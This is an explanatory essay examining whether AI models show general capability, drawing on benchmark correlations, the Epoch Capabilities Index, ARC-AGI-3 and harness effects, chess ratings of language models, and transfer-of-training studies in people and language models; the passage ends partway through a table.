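These percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers include. A sample that mixes very small and very large models usually produces a strong common factor, because the large ones do better on nearly everything. Public leaderboards also contain many slightly altered copies of the same few models, so a sample of 1,232 is less informative than 1,232 distinct models would be. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed more than 4,000 models from one such leaderboard, warns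 that overall scores contain substantial measurement noise, which makes it unclear when a higher rank reflects greater ability.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, analyzed a more varied set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For models released up to late 2025, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. The correlation was nearly as strong between benchmarks from different categories, such as math and coding, as between those from the same category. The two medians were 0.68 and 0.79, although Epoch's page is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which group.

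Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a similar collection of scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, well below the shares in the earlier studies but still a large common factor. Every benchmark contributed to it positively. Some models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so the analysis filled the gaps using the five most similar models. This may have made the scores look more consistent than they were.

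A smaller second component separated models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models good at vision and very hard math. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 scored among the lowest, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's effort at the time to make its models especially good at coding tasks that take many steps.

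### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also combines benchmark scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI describes a version based on 41 benchmarks. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, one with 140 should score 50%, and one with 150 about 88%. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

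This lets the program compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A took only an easy test and model C took only a hard one, while model B took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.2, the hard one must be 20 points more difficult. The program can then place A and C on the same scale.

Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a score. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models have any meaning. A table that Epoch AI published in 2026 includes these values:

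| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In September 2026, Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. Globaia, a website that presents Epoch's data, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so older scores can change. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in another edition of the index and 122 on Globaia. These values are within the interval in the table, but mixing editions could make gains look several points larger or smaller than they were.

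The rise since GPT-4 is much larger than this uncertainty, and it shows that models have improved across a broad set of tests, but not that a single ability is responsible. The formula gives each model only one capability value, so the index assumes a common scale. Epoch reports that the formula's predictions match the real scores very well, which supports using one number as a summary, but one number could summarize the scores well even if the improvement had many causes.

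A single overall score can also understate a specialized model's strengths. In November 2023, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model. Its ECI is 95.6, about the same as that of LLaMA-7B, a general model with roughly a fifth as many weights. Yi-34B, a general model of similar size released the same day, has an ECI of 117.0. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field.

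### What else could make the scores rise together?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

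Time alone can produce much of the correlation. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 20, 50 and 80 in math and 30, 55 and 85 in coding. The two sets of scores rise almost exactly together, even if one team worked only on math and another only on coding. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. One benchmark in its correlation study covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Comparing models from the same few months would be more informative, but there are fewer of them.

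Shared training data is another possible cause. Most large language models learn from much of the same Internet text, which covers law, chemistry, programming and thousands of other subjects. A developer that trains a larger model on more of this text will improve many skills at once, even if the model learns each one separately. Developers also buy specialized training material for particular fields. Epoch AI considers these purchases stronger evidence for the contingent explanation than Claudiness, since developers would have less reason to make them if improvements spread easily between fields. But the purchases aren't decisive evidence, because training in one field might still help with others.

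The samples also leave out the machines that would most weaken the correlation. Suppose four language models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in math and 10, 20, 30 and 40 in chess, so the correlation is 1. Adding a chess engine that scores 0 in math and 100 in chess changes the correlation to about −0.45. The language models haven't changed, but someone looking at all five systems would no longer think that math and chess depended on the same ability.

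Studies that compare language models can reasonably leave out chess engines, just as psychologists leave calculators out of studies of human intelligence. But a common factor found this way only describes how systems with similar designs and training differ from each other. It is no reason to expect that any machine with one impressive skill will have the others.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained for, and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. If they did, the deep explanation would become more likely. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data. A more direct approach is to train a system on one task and measure whether it improves at others.

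## Are narrow systems still the only examples?

When Kurzweil and Bostrom wrote, only specialized machines had matched people. That description would be out of date if a single machine matched people at many different things, whether through one underlying ability or thousands of separate ones. General-purpose models are the obvious candidates.

### What a counterexample must show

A convincing counterexample would have to meet four conditions:

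- It is one trained system that uses the same weights for every task. AlphaZero fails this condition because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.
- It performs many tasks that are unlike each other. A program that played chess, Go and shogi would still only play board games.
- It performs them about as well as people do, or better. GPS worked on eleven kinds of problem, but only on small examples.
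- It has some success on problems its developers did not prepare it for. Otherwise, it might be a very large collection of stored answers.

The fair comparison is with ordinary adults who know the task, because few people are champions at anything. A system could meet all four conditions and still be much less general than a person.

### One model and many tasks

By 2025, a single model could match people on a wide range of tests. GPT-5, for example, matched the level that Hendrycks and colleagues set for an educated adult in mathematics and in reading and writing.

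OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) lists some achievements of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on for decades. It also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI chose these examples, so the list leaves out any failures. But people outside OpenAI ran the games and showed them, and the tasks have very little in common.

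Some of these results depended on other software, such as tools for operating a computer. A model that uses a calculator program for arithmetic is partly a bundle, like the car with a chess program and a restaurant guide. But the model itself works out which problems need arithmetic, so nobody has to list them in advance.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

A model may do well on familiar kinds of work because its training data is so broad. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well a system handles something new. It is a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles and consists of 135 simple, turn-based games that come with no stated rules or goals.

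In one game, the controls lengthen, shorten or rotate colored parts of the scene. The player has to learn what each control does by trying it, guess what would complete the level, and plan a sequence of moves. A wrong guess about the goal may waste dozens of moves. Later levels require a deeper understanding of the game and count for more of the score.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level that a system completes, its score is

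(human actions / system's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error nearly worthless. Thinking between actions costs nothing.

An overall score of 62.7% could mean that a system needed about 26% more actions than the baseline on every level, or that it matched the baseline on some levels and failed the rest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that most of the missing points come from failed levels, because the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

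ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that each person could solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From less than 1% to 62.7%

The best models available when the test was released could barely play. The Decoder reported a top score of 0.37%, and ARC Prize later rescored another model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for an Anthropic model in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These scores all come from the basic setup ARC Prize uses to compare models.

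| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Part of the rise could come from a change in the human baseline. At release, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. In ARC Prize's September account, it is the median of those who completed the level. But even if the median player took twice as many actions as the second-best, the change could raise a model's score at most fourfold, and Astra's score is about 125 times that of Opus 4.6.

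### Why the harness matters

A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, though it could still see its past moves and brief notes about them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest entries disappeared too. An engineer working on a failing pump would also struggle if she forgot her theory after each test and had only a logbook with missing pages.

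The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. With it, Astra keeps its reasoning between actions and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long history instead of deleting the oldest parts.

Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it did worse with low reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%), which is hard to explain and a reason not to read too much into any single score.

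TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. A fairer comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. But the title overstates the harness's role. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to only 38.3%. Astra was tested on a different set of games, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but similar features did not bring the older model close to a perfect score.

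It also matters whether a harness contains knowledge of the test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to harnesses built specifically for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. One handmade harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a harness built to include as much human intelligence as possible scores 95.3% on the public games. In both cases, the designers did much of the problem-solving. Astra's memory features contain no such help.

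ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That is reasonable, because choosing what to write down is part of solving a long problem. But the human testers didn't lose their train of thought after every move, so the Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions in which people played. Either score shows some success on unfamiliar problems.

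### How well did Astra learn the games?

In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

This kind of efficiency is narrower than Chollet's. It counts a player's experience within a game, but not what the player already knew, and Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read. It also ignores cost. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run that scored 99.9%. At most 110 of the 135 games are outside the public set, so the run cost at least $171 per game. A human tester cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

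In a separate setup that let it write and run code, Astra, a general system, made its own narrow ones by building small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added a program for combat and another to predict how the patrols would move.

The individual games were new to Astra, but it may have seen others of the same type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training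 on games of this type, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out two months later. Its result is strong evidence that it can learn new games of a fairly familiar kind, but much weaker evidence that it can solve other new problems. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

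### Long projects for real clients

Most paid work takes longer than a puzzle game, and the person doing it often has to work out what the client wants. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a person about 11.5 hours. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects well enough for a reasonable client to accept the work.

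At the time, this was a severe failure for models that were already scoring well on many exams. But those agents were far weaker than Astra, so 2.5% is a poor estimate of what the best models could do by late 2026. Another test of professional work, OpenAI's GDPval, uses tasks from dozens of occupations. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to an EconoTimes article (2026) on the model's two scores. The ARC-AGI-3 score can't substitute for one, because it is clear when a game level is complete, while a client may only say that the drawing isn't quite right.

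### Chess as a test of unevenness

Chess is useful for testing general-purpose models because it has exact rules and their developers rarely build them for it. One individual runs a public leaderboard that rates language models on the scale of Lichess, a free chess website. These are some of its ratings from November 15, 2026:

| Model | Release | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 |
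| GPT-6 Astra (high reasoning) | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high reasoning) | April 2026 | 501 | 55 |
| Random legal moves | – | 400 | Fixed |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is probably stronger than Astra, but 13 games are too few to say by how much. The 95% interval for its rating runs from 2038 to 2449, and Astra's runs from 1895 to 2096. Both would beat most people who know the rules but are far weaker than a chess engine.

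GPT-5.5 is much more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in almost every other respect, but it plays chess little better than a program that picks moves at random. If the ratings are right, the older model, from 2023, would beat it in nearly every game. The older model was built to continue text, and its training may have included many written records of chess games. A chat model that OpenAI released three months before GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct has a rating of −250, so the older model's strong play did not come from being a generally better model.

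The same model can also play much better or worse depending on its settings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 with minimal reasoning and 1866 with medium reasoning. People also play worse when they play quickly, but a good club player doesn't drop to a beginner's level.

Astra's errors are unusual for a player of its strength. It sometimes attempts illegal moves, which club players seldom do. Its first attempt at a move is legal 99.5% of the time, so if each move is independent, the chance of making 40 moves without an illegal attempt is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. At that rate, it would attempt an illegal move in nearly one in five games of that length.

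### Why the ratings disagree

Another leaderboard rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, more than a thousand points below its 2178 on the individual's leaderboard. Ratings can differ this much because testers choose different opponents, rating scales and ways of presenting the game.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) treated each move as a new conversation with no record of earlier moves. The model had to request the board or a list of legal moves, then submit its choice in the right format, and it lost the game if it failed too many times. Models first played an opponent that moved at random. Nearly 72% of the games played by models without special reasoning training ended because the model failed to follow instructions. The researchers then tested the stronger models against a chess engine at several levels, using ratings from Chess.com. OpenAI's o3 scored 758 at its low reasoning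 setting, while one individual's leaderboard rates o3 at 1334.

These numbers measure somewhat different things. A model that understands chess but formats its moves badly will do poorly in LLM Chess. The scales differ too. The individual's leaderboard converts Astra's Lichess rating of 1996 to an estimated FIDE rating of about 1763.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, used a third method. Each model played 32 games against eight engine opponents and was instructed to analyze the position in detail before choosing a move. The ratings again use a Lichess scale.

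| Model, at high reasoning | Individual's leaderboard | Bhaskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1587 | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 735 | 1822 |

The two methods give Gemini nearly the same rating but differ by over a thousand points on Luna. They rank the models in the same order, and neither rates a general-purpose model close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess. That order is more reliable than any of the ratings. It is also fairly safe to say that the best models can play a respectable game, and that a small change in the test can make some of them play much worse.

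### A chess engine inside a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate Queen, their language model that plays chess and explains its moves. Queen is rated 2697, much higher than any general-purpose model they tested. Much of its strength comes from a network they took from Leela, the open-source chess engine.

The researchers connected the Leela network to a small, general-purpose language model, then trained the connection with questions about chess positions, starting with where the pieces were and progressing to what would happen after several moves. Next, they gave the system several thousand example explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The system then had a rating of 1782.

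The next seven rounds of training worked a little like AlphaZero's. Queen suggested three moves and analyzed the position after each one. A second language model combined those analyses into an explanation of the original position, and the researchers discarded the explanation if the chess engine Stockfish rated its main line worse than Queen's first attempt. Queen then trained on the remaining explanations. This taught it to reach conclusions in one step that had previously required looking ahead, and raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

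Some accounts of Queen misstate how much the Leela network contributed. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) subtracts 514, the rating without the network, from 2697 and concludes that removing the network lowers the rating by 2,183 points. But 2697 is the rating after the seven rounds, which the version without the network never went through. The fair comparison is between the ratings before those rounds, 1782 with the network and 514 without it. Bhaskar and colleagues assign 514 to models that lost all 32 games, so the true strength of the version without the network could be much lower.

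A test on chess puzzles is more informative. The early version chose an acceptable first move 73.9% of the time with the Leela network and 9.7% without it. A version that kept the network but skipped the training questions scored only 1.3%, so the network was not enough by itself.

The Leela network alone has a rating of 2987, according to Novaknown, so it would score about 84% against Queen. Some of the network's chess knowledge is lost when it is translated into words. Queen chooses much better moves than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its explanations contain more mistaken chess ideas, at least when Sol is the judge.

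Queen doesn't help refute the claim that only narrow systems reach human level. It writes fluent English, but Bhaskar and colleagues built it for chess, and it contains a specialist network. They think the same approach could work in robotics and other fields, but have tested it only on chess.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued that current language models already have general intelligence. In their view, it requires a wide range of abilities at a reasonable depth, but not perfection, success at every task or a mind that works like a human one. No person is perfect or good at everything, and we still call people generally intelligent. They cited strong results on expert-level problems and success in the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through text conversations.

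In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this weakens the original meaning of AGI. They say the term always required flexibility and reliable performance in new situations, not high scores on known tests. They share Hendrycks and colleagues' worry about training on near-copies of a test, and add that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting its judges' gullibility.

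They also argue that the same behavior can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but used different criteria. The models tended to give confident answers even when there was little evidence, while people often withheld judgment.

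Pointing out that a system works differently from a person is useful when it helps predict where the system will fail. A model that doesn't account for uncertainty will probably make mistakes on cases where uncertainty matters, even if its average score is good. But the difference isn't a failure in itself. If a model kept succeeding at new and varied problems, it would have general problem-solving ability, whatever process produced the answers.

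The economic part of their case is more dated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 which found that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, and that few companies had earned meaningful returns from it. Models have improved a lot since then. Companies can also be slow to adopt useful technology, so low returns are only indirect evidence of what AI can do.

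The two sides disagree mainly about how broad and reliable a system must be before it should be called "general", and neither position depends on AI still being narrow. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that language models perform well on tests in many fields, and a chess engine could not attempt those tests. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the models can do everything a person can.

Narrow systems are no longer the only ones that match people. General-purpose models perform many different kinds of tasks at least as well as an ordinary adult, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that at least one of them can also learn some unfamiliar games.

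Being as general as a person is a much higher standard, and the evidence doesn't show that any model has reached it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and Astra's gains from a better harness show how much a model can still depend on software that stores information for it. A person who takes over a water-treatment plant gets better at the job over months, as she learns which alarms to ignore and which pump fails in cold weather. Puzzle games and chess matches don't test whether a model could learn a job this way.

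## Does training on one task make people or machines better at others?

*Transfer* occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. Psychologists call it *near* transfer if the tasks are alike and *far* transfer if they are not, though there is no sharp boundary. If learning to service one brand of pump makes it easier for a technician to service another, that is near transfer. If chess lessons helped her find faults in pumps, that would be far transfer. Near transfer needs only some overlap between two skills, but frequent far transfer would suggest that training can improve something more general.

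### What a fair test needs

Suppose a class takes chess lessons for a year and its average math score rises from 50 to 58. Children get better at math anyway, so measuring the effect of chess requires a similar class that had no chess lessons. If that class went from 50 to 57, chess can account for only 1 point. Researchers usually divide such a difference by the standard deviation of the scores to compare results from different tests. If the standard deviation is 10, the effect here is 0.1. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, an effect of 0.1 is 1.5 points.

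Ideally, researchers assign people to the training at random and give the comparison group a different activity that is just as new and enjoyable. Otherwise, the trained group may do better because its members were more motivated from the start or expected to improve. The tests also have to differ from the training, since better scores on chess puzzles after chess lessons wouldn't be evidence of improvement at other tasks.

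Studies of language models also need to check whether the test questions and answers appeared in the Internet text the model was first trained on. If they did, later training could raise the model's score by making it better at repeating the answers.

### Short exercises

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901), Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had a few people practice estimating the areas of rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimeters. They became much more accurate, but improved only 44% as much on other shapes of the same size and 30% as much on larger rectangles. On shapes that were both larger and different, they improved 52% as much, which is odd if transfer weakens as tasks become less alike, and probably reflects the small number of people. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another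 only to the extent that the two share elements.

Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) ran a far larger study, *Putting Brain Training to the Test*, with viewers of a BBC science program. They analyzed results from 11,430 people who trained online for six weeks. One group practiced reasoning and planning, and another practiced memory, attention, arithmetic and visual tasks. A comparison group looked up answers to obscure questions. People improved at the exercises they practiced, but the trained groups gained hardly more than the comparison group on separate tests of reasoning and memory. The group that practiced memory could recall 0.03 more digits after training, while the comparison group could recall 0.2 more.

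The training was brief, typically a few hours in total, so the study can't rule out benefits from much longer practice. But it shows that people can improve at reasoning exercises without noticeably improving on reasoning tests.

### Chess lessons and mathematics

In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies with more than 5,000 participants. Pupils who took chess lessons did better than others by 0.34 standard deviations overall and by 0.38 in mathematics. Very few of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so chess itself may not have caused the gain. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet looked at chess, music and memory training and found that effects tended to be smaller in better-designed studies.

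*Chess in Schools* (John Jerrim and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in England with a much stronger design. It randomly assigned 100 primary schools, with about 4,000 pupils aged nine and ten, either to receive 30 hours of chess lessons over a year or to carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups' scores on national mathematics tests differed by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is effectively nothing. Comparing chess with ordinary schooling should have favored chess if novelty or enthusiasm alone could raise scores. A short-lived benefit could have faded before the tests, but advocates of chess lessons generally promise a more lasting one.

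### What a year of school does

Schooling seems to raise scores on intelligence tests. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education adds 1 to 5 IQ points. The estimate depends on how a study separates the effect of school from the tendency of brighter children to stay in school longer.

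| How the studies isolate the effect | IQ points per year |
|---|---|
| Comparing people who had similar scores before their education diverged | 1.2 |
| Comparing people before and after a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Comparing children of nearly the same age on either side of a school entry date | 5.2 |

"How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?", a 2018 meta-analysis, estimated that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by about 3.4 points on average. The most persuasive evidence comes from changes in the law that lengthened compulsory schooling, because pupils didn't choose the extra time. Comparisons based on school-entry cutoff dates give the largest estimate, but they mostly concern children who are still at school, and some of that gain may not last.

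These results are compatible with the failure of chess lessons, which took far fewer hours than a year of school. A school year contains perhaps 900 hours of lessons. If 900 hours add 3.4 IQ points, then 30 hours at the same rate add about 0.11 points, or less than 0.01 standard deviations. No trial of this size could detect so small an effect. The English result is good evidence that chess is not an unusually efficient way to train the mind, but it can't show that an hour of chess does less for general ability than an hour of school.

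Schooling could raise IQ scores without raising *g*, the common factor in human test scores. Pupils learn vocabulary, arithmetic and how to work through a test, and each of these could raise some of the scores. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) examined this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, using data from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took a range of tests at about 70. In the best-fitting model, education improved particular skills directly and had no effect on *g*. This suggests that schooling raises scores by teaching many separate skills, though the study covered only one group of people and the result depends on a statistical model.

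### Training a language model on mathematics

Experiments with language models avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers can make identical copies of a model, train each copy differently and give all of them the same tests. They also don't have to account for participants trying harder because they expect to improve.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that had received only its initial training on text, on about 47,000 math problems. One copy learned to predict each word of a larger model's worked solutions. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. Each figure below is the average percentage score on four tests.

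| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science questions and programming | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the middle row, but the four scores average 51.0.) Both methods taught the model mathematics, but imitation badly damaged its other language skills. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey of more than 20 publicly available models. Most models with strong math results had not carried the gains over to other fields, but those trained by reinforcement learning transferred them more consistently.

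The likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes a model less. The model practices on text it wrote itself, so training mostly changes the odds of things it was already fairly likely to write. To check this, the researchers asked for an email telling a boss that the user was quitting. They then counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the original model would have ranked differently, and found 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively," which are useful for solving a hard equation but not for writing a resignation letter.

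About two-thirds of the average gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. On a set of medical exam questions, the score rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%. The researchers' transfer index is also hard to trust. It divides the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in math, so a model that improves very little at math can get a very high score. Another copy trained by imitation improved least at math and scored 741.5 for transfer to other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

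### From simple games to mathematics

Mathematics and programming have a lot in common, so a bigger test of transfer is whether playing simple games can improve a model's mathematics. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker against themselves. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, since the jack can't win. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet should call if the opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the king, because calling then breaks even on average, while folding loses one chip.

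The researchers then gave the models six math tests and two tests of science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | Imitating games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
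| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of 10.5 points from tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and a toy version of poker is remarkably large for far transfer, but it appears only in the first three models, which had not yet been trained to answer questions in the usual way. The last two had that training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play did better than training against opponents that never changed. Training collapsed against random opponents, and the model's progress against a fixed version of Google's Gemini leveled off once it learned to exploit that opponent.

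In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and could already follow instructions, on 36,000 positions from a two-player version of the video game Snake and 36,000 puzzles about whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Its average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on three mathematics tests with pictures, and from 44.8% to 57.1% on two geometry tests. Its general visual skills barely changed.

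As a control, the researchers rewarded randomly chosen Snake moves instead of good ones. The model's average score on mathematics, geometry and counting blocks in pictures rose only from 49.1% to 49.4%, compared with 62.3% after proper training on Snake. The model therefore had to learn something about the game to get the benefit. Training the model to imitate correct moves made it worse at mathematics.

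Some of the improvement in mathematics may have come from the prompts rather than the game. The Snake prompts suggested ways to reason, such as adding the horizontal and vertical steps to find the distance to the nearest apple. Without these suggestions, training on Snake raised the math average only from 47.7% to 48.0%, though geometry scores still rose by about 5 points.

Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat one trained directly on mathematics, by 0.5 points in math and 28.7 in geometry. The geometry comparison is misleading because the math-trained model scored 3.8% on one of the two tests, compared with 45.6% for the untrained model. A drop that steep looks more like a problem with how it wrote its answers than a loss of geometry skill. The math-trained model beat theirs on the other geometry test.

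### Newer experiments

Later work has produced similar gains. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the results of searches through game positions, including how good each possible move was. The model's win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%, and its average score on six math tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. *Stratagem* (2026) builds on SPIRAL and reports further gains over it in mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

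Scores from different studies are hard to compare, however. The same untrained model averaged 32.4 in the SPIRAL study and 24.1 in the newer one, on what appear to be the same six math tests. The 8-point difference comes from how the researchers ran and graded the tests, and it is not much smaller than the gains either study attributes to games.

An earlier large study of training on puzzles had mixed in math problems, so nobody could tell which had helped. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used only puzzles after the model's initial training on text. On a set of very hard olympiad-style problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

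### Chess training that barely transferred

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on discussions of chess and on games between other language models, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of its moves. The model's rating in their tournament rose from 1335 to 1776. They also tested it on six tasks outside chess.

| Test | Before chess training | After |
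|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 25.9 | 48.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.6 | 19.3 |
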